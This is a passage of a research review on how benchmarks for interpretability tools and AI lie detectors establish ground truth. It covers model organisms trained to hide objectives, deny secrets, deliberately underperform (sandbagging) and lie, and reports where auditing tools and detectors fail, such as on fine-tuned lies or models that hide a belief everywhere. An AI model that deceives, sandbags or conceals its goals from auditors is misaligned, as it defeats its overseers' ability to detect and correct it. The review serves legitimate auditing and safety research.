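The designers' requirement of more than 95% accuracy excludes large departures from the tree. A tree of depth four has 16 endpoints. If each one covers about the same share of cases, a model that always gives the wrong answer at one endpoint loses 6.25 points of accuracy and fails. But a model can pass with a slightly different threshold. If the tree's threshold for estimated risk is 70 and the model's is 73, their answers differ only on cases between those values, which might be 3% of the total.

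Even perfect accuracy would not show that the model contains a tree. Take the rule "yes if logging is off and oversight is low". One tree tests logging first, and another tests oversight first. A third procedure has no branches at all. It counts how many of the two conditions hold and says yes if

(1 if logging is off) + (1 if oversight is low) ≥ 2.

All three give the same answer in every case. An interpretability method's claim that a model tests logging first could therefore be wrong even if the planted tree does test it first, and Pando's scores would not reveal the error. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store trees. They use the trees only to determine which fields matter.

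The list of fields is much safer, but the designers would also need to reject trees in which a field makes no difference to the result. Suppose a tree tests logging and then tests oversight in both branches. If both answers under "logging off" are yes and both under "logging on" are no, oversight never affects the result, and a perfect model can ignore it. The designers require a rough balance between yes and no answers, but that alone does not exclude this tree.

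In each test of a tool, an investigator gets ten of the model's answers and the tool's output for the same cases. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 more cases. The accuracy score measures how often these predictions match the model's own answers. The field score is an F1 score that compares the fields in the proposed rule with those in the planted tree. The table shows the results for models trained to give no explanation.

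| What the investigator received besides the ten answers | Accuracy, graded against the model | Field score, graded against the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based attribution method | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| The model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, chosen by gradient | 74.9% | 63.2% |
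| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 61.6% |

The two gradient methods lead on both the field score and accuracy, so the main conclusion does not depend on the planted tree being right. If the models had often used other fields, a faithful method should have improved the predictions while doing badly on the field score. Instead, relevance patching raised the field score by 16.8 points and accuracy by only 4.7. Zhong and colleagues explain that accuracy rose less because someone who knows the right fields still has to find the thresholds.

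The models that give false reasons must read the irrelevant fields to write those reasons. A tool that highlights these fields is therefore wrong about what drives the decision, but it has found fields that the model does use. The false reasons misled few of the investigators. With relevance patching, these fields made up 5.7% of the fields mentioned, close to the 5.1% expected by chance. For investigators that relied on the model's stated reasons, the share was 21.8%, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

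### Traces of the training data

A tool can also succeed by detecting how the designers planted a behaviour. Minder and colleagues demonstrated this with 33 model organisms, based on seven language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their procedure never has to trigger the behaviour:

1. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the behaviour.
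2. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's internal values from those of the fine-tuned model and averaged the result over all the texts.
3. They translated this average difference into words, or added it to the fine-tuned model's internal values while it wrote an answer.

As a formula, the difference at position j is

d_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before fine-tuning),

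where h_j stands for the internal values in the middle layer. When they added this difference to the cat-loving model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cats. An investigator with access to such results identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

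Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting to what all the training examples have in common. When they removed the constant difference, the fine-tuned models did worse on their training data but better on unrelated text. The constant difference might not appear in a model that learned the same behaviour during broad training, from a few examples scattered among millions. A tool that relies on it would then fail on the models auditors care about, despite an excellent score on the benchmark.

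The traces can also reveal the subject of a behaviour without revealing the behaviour itself. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The investigator concluded that the model's training concerned "technical culinary instruction" and received 3 points out of 5, although it had not found the false facts. A lenient grader would give a tool credit for detecting only the topic of the training data.

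AuditBench's results fit this explanation. The tool that lets a model continue raw text succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had been trained to write documents about their own behaviour and then to imitate the rewritten answers. On models trained with transcripts and KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should include several training methods.

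Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

### Equal behaviour, different training

AuditBench cannot show how much of this variation comes from the training method, because its models also differ in how strongly they show their behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made this difference as small as they could. They planted three harmless behaviours in models of about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

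They planted each behaviour in seven ways. In six, they fine-tuned a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, they repeated the original DPO stage of the model OLMo2-1B, whose training data are public, after changing some of the data to favour the behaviour. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

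For each behaviour, they adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the models showed it about equally often on held-out trigger prompts. Nearly all the models had rates within 6 percentage points of the rate for the model from the seventh method. On unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of responses on average. They excluded the submarine models trained on documents because these revealed the behaviour in ordinary output.

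They then tried four tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. The tools' success varied widely between models that had the same behaviour at the same strength. The models from the modified DPO stage had the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and for steering in essentially every comparison. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods depended on the behaviour, the tool and the base model.

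A further experiment used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns by imitating the answers of another (the teacher). The student came from a different base model and never saw the teacher's training data. The table shows how often, on average, the activation oracles led an investigator to the right behaviour.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Success with activation oracles |
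|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training in the modified DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which leaves a signature in the model. A student model learns the behaviour from answers in its teacher's normal style and doesn't acquire the signature.

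Their results for mixing in unrelated data differ from those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the source of the training data for the submarine models also changed how easily the tools found the behaviour. Changing only the order of the training examples had little effect in the cake models, so chance during training probably doesn't explain the main results.

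The planted answer in these experiments is right, so a tool that doesn't find the behaviour has missed it. But a tool's score on models trained with one method is weak evidence of how it would score on models trained with another. The models are very small and the behaviours harmless, so the size of the effect could be different in large models with dangerous behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues point out that equal rates on the trigger prompts do not guarantee equal behaviour on other prompts.

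### Damage to general ability

Two models can show a planted behaviour equally often even when one of them has become much worse in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives an example from the Lottery models. Two models trained on false facts about cakes both showed the behaviour in about 71% of responses, but in ordinary chat one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself.

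Wang and colleagues propose checking general knowledge, chat quality and the naturalness of a model's reasoning and internal values, as well as the behaviour. They list 11 earlier projects, all of which reported how often the behaviour occurred. They credit only four of these with measuring general knowledge, and none with a full measure of chat quality. (Sheshadri and colleagues did test how well three of their retrained models follow instructions, and found that they kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on average.)

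To measure the naturalness of reasoning, they ask a judge to tell the model organism's solutions to maths problems from the original model's. If the judge is right in a share d of cases, the score is

2 × (1 − d), up to a maximum of 1.

A judge that guesses is right half the time (d = 0.5), which gives a model a perfect score. 80 Pando models trained to give no explanation averaged 0.467, which means the judge was right about 77% of the time. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's. One of them gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Zhong and colleagues intended these models to be uninformative about their reasons, but the damage extended to tasks unrelated to the planted rule.

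Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 models with DPO on the same rules, which restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate values into words, improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Among 19 Lottery models, its success correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. In these cases, damage seems to have made the tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model, whereas the traces found by Minder and colleagues make tools look better.

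The relationship between damage to a model and a tool's score does not always go in the same direction. Wang and colleagues planted three biases in medical models based on Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis whenever the patient is a woman. They required the models to give biased answers often when the relevant feature was present and rarely when it was changed, for example by making the patient a man. A tool similar to the logit lens detected more of the race bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Researchers therefore can't simply adjust a tool's score for the damage. The correlations also don't show that damage causes the differences, because the training method might affect both.

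In the medical models, DPO preserved more of the original model's ability than imitation did. The best results came from averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

In one model biased by the patient's age, q = 0.8 gave about the same rate of biased answers as full training, and the model's accuracy and reasoning were closer to the original's. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak to count as planted.

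Wang and colleagues also advise against routinely mixing in chat data. In all six comparisons, mixing made the reasoning less natural because the models picked up the style of the added data, such as bullet points. Their medical models already had almost no readable traces, so mixing had little to correct. For models with strong traces, a designer may have to accept less natural reasoning to reduce the traces.

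Damage can also show up as inconsistency. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that fine-tuned model organisms often contradicted themselves when asked for several answers about subjects including AI safety and their own inner workings, while leading commercial models rarely did. It concludes that many common model organisms may be "broken". A model that contradicts itself this way might have no stable view for an auditor to discover.

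Some newer projects measure this damage while building their models. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) tested its models after each stage of training. Training on synthetic documents and example answers made the models' preferences less coherent, but by much less than in earlier model organisms. Reinforcement learning added little further harm, and the models kept almost all of their general ability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies models that deliberately underperform when looking for security flaws. It checks whether they underperform only on the hard flaws, and also measures their general ability and the coherence of their preferences.

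## Does a planted behaviour show that the model holds the planted belief?

A model trained to say something false may not believe that it is false. This is a problem for benchmarks of lie detectors, which use a model's words or internal activations to judge whether it is lying. On a common definition, a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. The benchmark's labels must therefore be right about the model's beliefs as well as its output, and checking those beliefs is itself a kind of lie detection.

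Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue and be lying. But it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned "green" as a fixed response to questions about the sky, with no sense of saying anything false. A detector that reports no lie is wrong only in the first case, but a benchmark that labels every such answer a lie will score the detector as wrong in all three.

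### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test detectors of strategic deception. A model deceives strategically when it systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some result. Labelling an example requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, and Smith et al. describe three ways to get these wrong.

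The planted behaviour may be a habit. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, not because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet. One test is whether the dog stops whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is also following a habit, and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

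The model may be playing a part. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but a novelist who wrote the same scene would not be deceiving anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the writer of such prompts probably had, it often answered that the writer was an AI safety researcher.

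The prompt may also change what the model believes. Researchers often treat a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief and call a contradictory answer in another context a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its role when told to stop roleplaying. Smith and colleagues think Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, in which case its false statements about itself were honest. It seems less likely that Gemini was merely obeying the prompt, since telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

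These problems affect many labels. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples, mostly by comparing a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with all the available information, about 25% changed. Detectors trained on some types of lie reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those types but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of their ground truth may be wrong. A model playing a company's spokesman may hold different beliefs in that role, and a detector trained on its answers would then learn to recognise a change of context rather than a lie.

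Smith and colleagues point out that after fine-tuning a belief into a model, one still has to check whether the training worked, using the same methods as for any other belief. They had once hoped that fine-tuning would avoid these problems. If the training also teaches the model to hide the belief, asking about it won't help, so the belief has to show in other behaviour. This fits their view that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict what it does. They accept that several descriptions of a model's beliefs may predict its behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact about which is right.

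### The evidence for seven families of models

Cooney and colleagues looked for such evidence in seven families of publicly available model organisms.

| Models | What they do | Designers' evidence of a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Perform badly unless the prompt contains a password | Only the behaviour |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | Only the behaviour |
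| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours and avoid confessing | Only the behaviour |
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word but never say it | The hints identify a word that was absent from the training data |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction but deny being able to decode it | They follow it although the decoded text was absent from the training data |
| Soft-Trigger | Do worse on yes/no questions when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase | They respond to phrases that were absent from the training data |
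| Gender Secret | Assume that the user is male, or female, but deny knowing | They use the assumption in new tasks that don't ask about it |

The second family's designers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). The evidence for Taboo is better, but a model trained on hints about a ship, for instance, could still learn to talk about harbours and sails by reflex, without any internal record of the secret word. Cooney and colleagues consider Gender Secret the strongest of the seven.

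The survey shows that nobody has established that the other models hold the beliefs, though they may still hold them. Most of the designers wanted to test auditing tools, and the behaviour may be enough for that. This uncertainty becomes a problem when other researchers use the same models to grade lie detectors.

Many of these models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. The original model, which has no planted objective, answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective and no when asked whether it had a secret objective. *Did you lie?* reports false confession rates of 17% to 27% for this model across three sets of questions. On questions about four AuditBench behaviours, the model falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. If a model can't report its own objectives reliably, a false denial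 may be a mistake, so a detector that finds no lie may be right.

### Thirteen models that write down their secret

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Seven each have one of four behaviours adapted from AuditBench, such as inventing citations on AI safety. Four have a gender secret, and two deliberately do badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages.

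To make each model, they wrote instructions that described the secret and told the model to reason about it but deny it in its answers. They ran the original Qwen model with these instructions on about 2,000 invented questions, mixed with ordinary trivia, and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections to the transcripts. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the corrected transcripts.

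One of the resulting models believes, or behaves as if it believes, that the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny knowing it, then says it doesn't have that information.

As their main check, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had also trained the models to write this reasoning, so the words "I do know the user is female" could be another fixed response, in the reasoning instead of the answer.

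They therefore tested the gender and maths models on new kinds of task where the secret was relevant but not asked about. One was a hedge-fund interview puzzle with a maths problem disguised in words. On an average of 94% of such questions, the two maths models reasoned about underperforming.

For the gender secret, they also tested earlier models. The original models come from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which tested concealment with direct questions such as "What gender do you have on file for me?" On the new tasks, the original model trained to assume a female user still assumed a male one 23% of the time. A later model by Kretschmar and colleagues, trained to assume a male user, did so 49% of the time. The new models built from Qwen 3.5 acted on the gender they were trained to assume in 60% of cases on average, and those built from Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%.

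Even a model with a perfectly stable belief would not score 100%, because one can often answer well without using the user's gender, so there is no obvious pass mark. The male models are harder to judge, since French uses masculine forms by default and a model may write "je suis allé" without assuming anything about the user. The original female model's 23% error rate is clearer evidence of a weak belief. The new models transfer better, which makes it unlikely that they learned only a narrow reflex, and on Smith and colleagues' practical view, such transfer is much of what it means to have a belief. But Cooney and colleagues report no such test for the seven AuditBench-style models, so the only evidence that those models hold their beliefs is the written reasoning.

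### Detector results on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on these models and on models that they had simply instructed to lie. For the prompted lies, they used trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy,

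balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of lies detected + share of honest answers accepted),

so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares prompted lies by the two original Qwen models with trained lies by the 13 new ones. The figures are medians, except for the judge's range on prompted lies, which gives its scores on the two Qwen models.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
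| Reasoning judge | GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal values when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | Internal values during the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | The model's yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. Good results on prompted lies did not carry over to trained ones, but the near-chance scores understate the Apollo probe's performance. Cooney and colleagues set its threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary responses. The probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 0.91 to 0.75, but at 0.75 the probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers.

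Training explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues gave an original Qwen model the gender secret through instructions alone, the Apollo and unrelated-questions detectors already scored at chance (0.50 and 0.51), so they evidently work poorly on this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 in the same test, so its low score on the trained gender models seems to come from the fine-tuning.

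That result still has two explanations. The probe may miss trained lies, or the trained model may deny its secret without representing the denial as a lie, in which case the probe is partly right. This is the blame problem again, and choosing between the explanations depends on how far one trusts the evidence about what the model believes.

### Proving a belief is itself lie detection

Cooney and colleagues admit that their approach is circular. To label a denial as a lie, they must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore include only models whose lies some method can already detect. They could never verify a label for the most worrying kind of model, one that hides its belief everywhere.

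The method used to verify the planted belief also affects how detectors rank. In one benchmark, the researchers kept only responses in which the belief was visible in the reasoning, and the best detector was the one that reads the reasoning. They say that its score of 0.82 is partly a result of this selection. Verifying beliefs from internal values would presumably favour probes in the same way. Smith and colleagues add that labels taken from written reasoning miss any deception the model doesn't write down, which may become more common as models grow more capable.

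A detector can even succeed without any evidence from the model it is judging. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, demonstrated this with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B had answered half of them correctly in all five attempts and the other half wrongly every time. The researchers attached the same reply to every question, saying that the model didn't know the answer, and counted it as a lie if Gemma did know. Three other models, acting as judges, told the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Since the replies were identical, the judges were probably using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. Predicting the label from whether one judge could answer the question correctly worked even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Like an edge filter that finds planted shapes without using the network, such a judge can score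 well on a benchmark of common facts and fail when a model hides something only it knows.

### How deeply do models believe implanted facts?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, treat belief as a matter of degree. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They then ran three kinds of test:

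- For generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact only indirectly. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- For robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text that stated the fact, or had another model argue against it for four turns.
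- For internal representations, they trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones and applied it to the implanted fact.

The results depended heavily on the method. A persuasive system prompt made the model use the fact in related tasks, but the model often gave it up when challenged. Editing the weights with AlphaEdit often planted one consequence of the fact without a coherent belief. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents did best in all three kinds of test, although beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge remained fragile. The model that was taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

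Direct questions were a poor measure of how deeply a model held a belief. A model told to pretend that a fact was true did well on them, but much worse when told to examine its own reasoning. Training on more varied documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but greatly improved performance on the indirect tasks. A benchmark designer who asks only direct questions about the planted fact could therefore mistake a shallow belief for a deep one.

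Probes give inconclusive evidence about whether the model holds the planted belief. The standard probe usually classed facts from a system prompt as true, even though the model readily abandoned them. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes identified most of the falsehoods but none of the invented events dated after the model's training data ended. They may have partly detected the style of the synthetic documents, so the model may still believe an implanted fact that a probe can tell from a truth.

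Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, and rewarded it for using the fact without mentioning the tag. They measured belief in nearly the same way, and they acknowledge that this training made the measure harder to trust. A designer who trains a model until it passes a test of belief, then cites the test as evidence of belief, has the same problem.

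### Does an auditor need to know what a model believes?

One can object that auditors want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors. A detector that responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying could still be useful alongside other tools. A model might also pursue a bad goal without being aware of it, and even a perfect lie detector would then find nothing. A benchmark meant to help prevent harmful behaviour only needs a model that behaves badly, which testers can check directly.

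Smith and colleagues think purely behavioural tests may be a promising practical approach. For example, one could measure whether a model acts differently when it is more obvious that someone is testing it. They note that such tests would not strictly be deception detection.

The "strong hope" is that a detector could support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". Cooney and colleagues argue that a dangerous model may need to know its goal in many situations to pursue it without being caught. Evidence of such a belief could be more informative than a single bad action, which might be a mistake. They conclude that current detectors are far from meeting the strong hope but might still meet the weak one.

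There is also some evidence that two models can give the same false answer and differ in what they do elsewhere. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, planted 12 false facts in Qwen3.6-27B in two ways. One set of training data came from a model told to assert the fact and never admit that it was false, the other from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. Afterwards, they used a probe to measure how much of the original belief survived:

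surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of planted false ones) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A negative value means that the planted fact now looks truer to the probe than the real one.

Most models trained on the story had negative values. For 11 of the 12 facts, they also gave fewer harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions than the models trained simply to assert the fact. Among the models trained to assert the fact, the frequency of misaligned answers correlated strongly with surviving belief (0.96). The two sets of training data differed in wording, so belief may not be the only cause of the difference. An auditor who checked only whether the models stated the planted fact would have missed this difference.

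## How can a benchmark's ground truth be guaranteed or checked?

A designer can guarantee part of the ground truth by making the task impossible without the planted feature, or by setting the network's weights by hand. A designer can also give up the planted answer and measure how each part of the input affects the trained model's output. Designers who use a planted answer with an ordinary trained model have to test whether the model matches it.

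### Making every other cue useless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to force a model to use a planted feature. In their running example, a network classifies X-rays as showing cancer or not, and the planted feature is a watermark. The network could ignore the watermark and learn from the medical signs, so they first make those signs less useful by keeping each image's label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They then add the watermark according to the new labels.

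A model that ignores the watermark can learn nothing from an image except what its original label probably was. If it always gives the original label, it is right with probability r. If it always gives the opposite label, it is right with probability 1 − r. Any mixture of the two strategies falls in between, so

expected accuracy without the planted feature ≤ max(r, 1 − r).

A model that beats this limit must be using the watermark. The limit is 80% when r = 0.8 and falls to 50% when r = 0.5, because the new labels are then random.

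A model can also beat the limit by luck on a small test set, and Zhou and colleagues use the binomial distribution to bound this chance. With a limit of 50%, a model that doesn't use the watermark has about a 25% chance of getting at least 12 of 20 images right, but about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 120 of 200 right.

### Use is not exclusive use

Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the watermark agrees with them on 90% of the images. A model that always follows the watermark is 90% accurate, which is the best possible result. Now suppose a model follows the watermark on a share u of the images and decides the rest by something else, such as the brightness of the scan. It gets half of the rest right, so its accuracy is

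0.9u + 0.5(1 − u) = 0.5 + 0.4u.

| Images decided by the watermark | Images decided by something else | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 75% | 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 25% | 75% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

A model with 70% accuracy is far above the limit, so it certainly uses the watermark. But it may classify half of the images by their brightness, and a faithful explanation of those images would highlight areas outside the watermark. This explanation would be wrong according to an answer key that contained only the watermark.

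The closer a model's accuracy is to the maximum, the less it can be relying on cues other than the planted one. Zhou and colleagues mostly planted features that matched the new labels perfectly, and they required an accuracy of more than 95%. A model at 95% could still use something else to classify one image in ten, since it would get half of those right by chance. Even a model at 100% may need only part of a planted watermark. The rest of the image may also change the model's confidence without changing its answer, and many attribution methods explain the model's score, not just its answer.

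A model can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the answer key every area that any planted change could affect. The guarantee also requires that planting the feature changes nothing outside those areas. For instance, if the software that added the watermark also compressed the whole file differently, a network could use traces of the compression anywhere in the image.

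### What Zhou and colleagues found

They trained 100 networks on images of easily confused pairs of bird species, after replacing the species labels with coin tosses. In the images with a positive label, they made one of five changes: blurring the edges, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe or adding a watermark. They graded explanations using only the 70% of networks that reached 95% accuracy. For the rest, the guarantee that the network relied on the planted feature was weaker or absent, even though that feature was the only useful cue in the data.

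For the accurate networks, nearly all the importance should have fallen in the altered area, but none of the five attribution methods consistently placed it there. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, placed an average of 69% of the importance there, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods usually did better when the evidence was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Since the networks had to use the altered area, these poor results are mostly due to the methods.

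Zhou and colleagues also raised r, which made the birds themselves useful again, and used Shapley values to work out how much importance the altered area deserved. For a nearly perfect network, they calculated a share of at least

1.5 − r,

which is all of the importance at r = 0.5 and at least half of it at r = 1. But at r = 1 the accuracy limit is 100%, so a network could ignore the watermark completely and still be perfect. The formula would give the watermark half the credit anyway, because it measures how well one could predict the label from the watermark. At high values of r, this key describes the data more than the network.

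In a text experiment, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They tested attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words and which some researchers treat as explanations. Because the labels were random, the network must have relied on the articles to be more than 97% accurate. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

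Rationale models, which select some of the words and classify the text using only those words, did much better, and almost all the words they selected were articles. But when only half of each review contained informative articles, they also selected some of the uninformative articles in the other half.

Zhou and colleagues recommend trying an explanation method on a model that is certain to use a known feature before applying it to the model of interest.

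### Networks designed by hand

If a designer sets the weights directly, training can't produce an unexpected rule. The main network in *AttributionLab* looks at an image with several coloured patches and names the colour that covers the most pixels. Its basic part recognises a single whole number. With ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the designers first test whether x is above i:

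above(i, x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

They then test whether x equals N:

equals(N, x) = ReLU(above(N − 1, x) − above(N, x)).

The table shows how this works for N = 5.

| x | above(4, x) | above(5, x) | equals(5, x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A colour consists of a red, a green and a blue value, so the network uses three of these detectors, adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a patch affects the count equally, so the designers know the network needs the whole patch. Pixels of one colour count in favour of that colour and against the others, so the ground truth includes both positive and negative scores.

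Several methods did well only with the right settings. Integrated gradients, which compares an image with a baseline, failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the image's true background, a very dark grey. LIME's results depended on how the user divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that counted for an answer with those that counted against it.

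The designers treat these results only as a sanity check, which can expose an unfaithful method but can't prove that a method is faithful.

*XAI-Units* lets researchers compare handmade networks with trained ones on the same data. In one task, one column can cancel another, as when a recent dose of fever medicine makes a normal temperature uninformative. In another, a category determines how much weight a number receives. The table gives the average error of four methods over five trials (lower is better).

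| Method | Cancelling columns, handmade | Cancelling columns, trained | Interacting columns, handmade | Interacting columns, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT, a related method | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

Integrated gradients' error was nearly three times as large on the handmade network with cancelling columns as on the trained ones. The designers think this is because the cancellation pushes the handmade network's gradients to zero, while a trained network probably spreads the calculation over many neurons. With interacting columns, integrated gradients was perfect on the handmade network but about as good as Shapley values on the trained ones. A method's rank on handmade networks may therefore not reliably predict its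 rank on ordinary ones, although the trained networks may also have departed from the planted formula.

Even when the designer knows every weight, the correct importance scores depend on how importance is defined. Suppose a network takes a number x and a category, and outputs x when the category is 0 and 3x when it is 1. For x = 2 and category 1, the output is 6. XAI-Units sets the number to 0 first, which lowers the output from 6 to 0. Changing the category to 0 then has no effect, so the answer key gives the number a score of 6 and the category a score of 0. Changing the category first would lower the output from 6 to 2, giving the category 4 and the number 2. Shapley values average the two orders, giving the number 4 and the category 2. All three pairs of scores describe the network correctly, but the benchmark counts the last two as errors.

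XAI-Units uses the opposite order for cancelling columns, removing the category first. It provides no correct scores for general logical formulas because its designers found no suitable baseline for them.

Handmade networks are good for finding mistakes in software. On a network with some irrelevant inputs, the version of DeepLIFT in the popular Captum library had an average error of 62.9. XAI-Units traced this to a step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and the corrected version had no error. With an ordinary network, no one could have been sure that those inputs were irrelevant.

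Some benchmarks use networks that fall between handmade and ordinary ones. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviewed 16 image benchmarks with artificial ground truth and found no consensus on the best way to evaluate explanations. One of these benchmarks, by Rao and colleagues, uses mosaics of several images and networks modified so that the predictions for different classes cannot influence one another. This helps establish which image in the mosaic a prediction depends on, but not which part of that image.

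### Measuring the answer on the trained model

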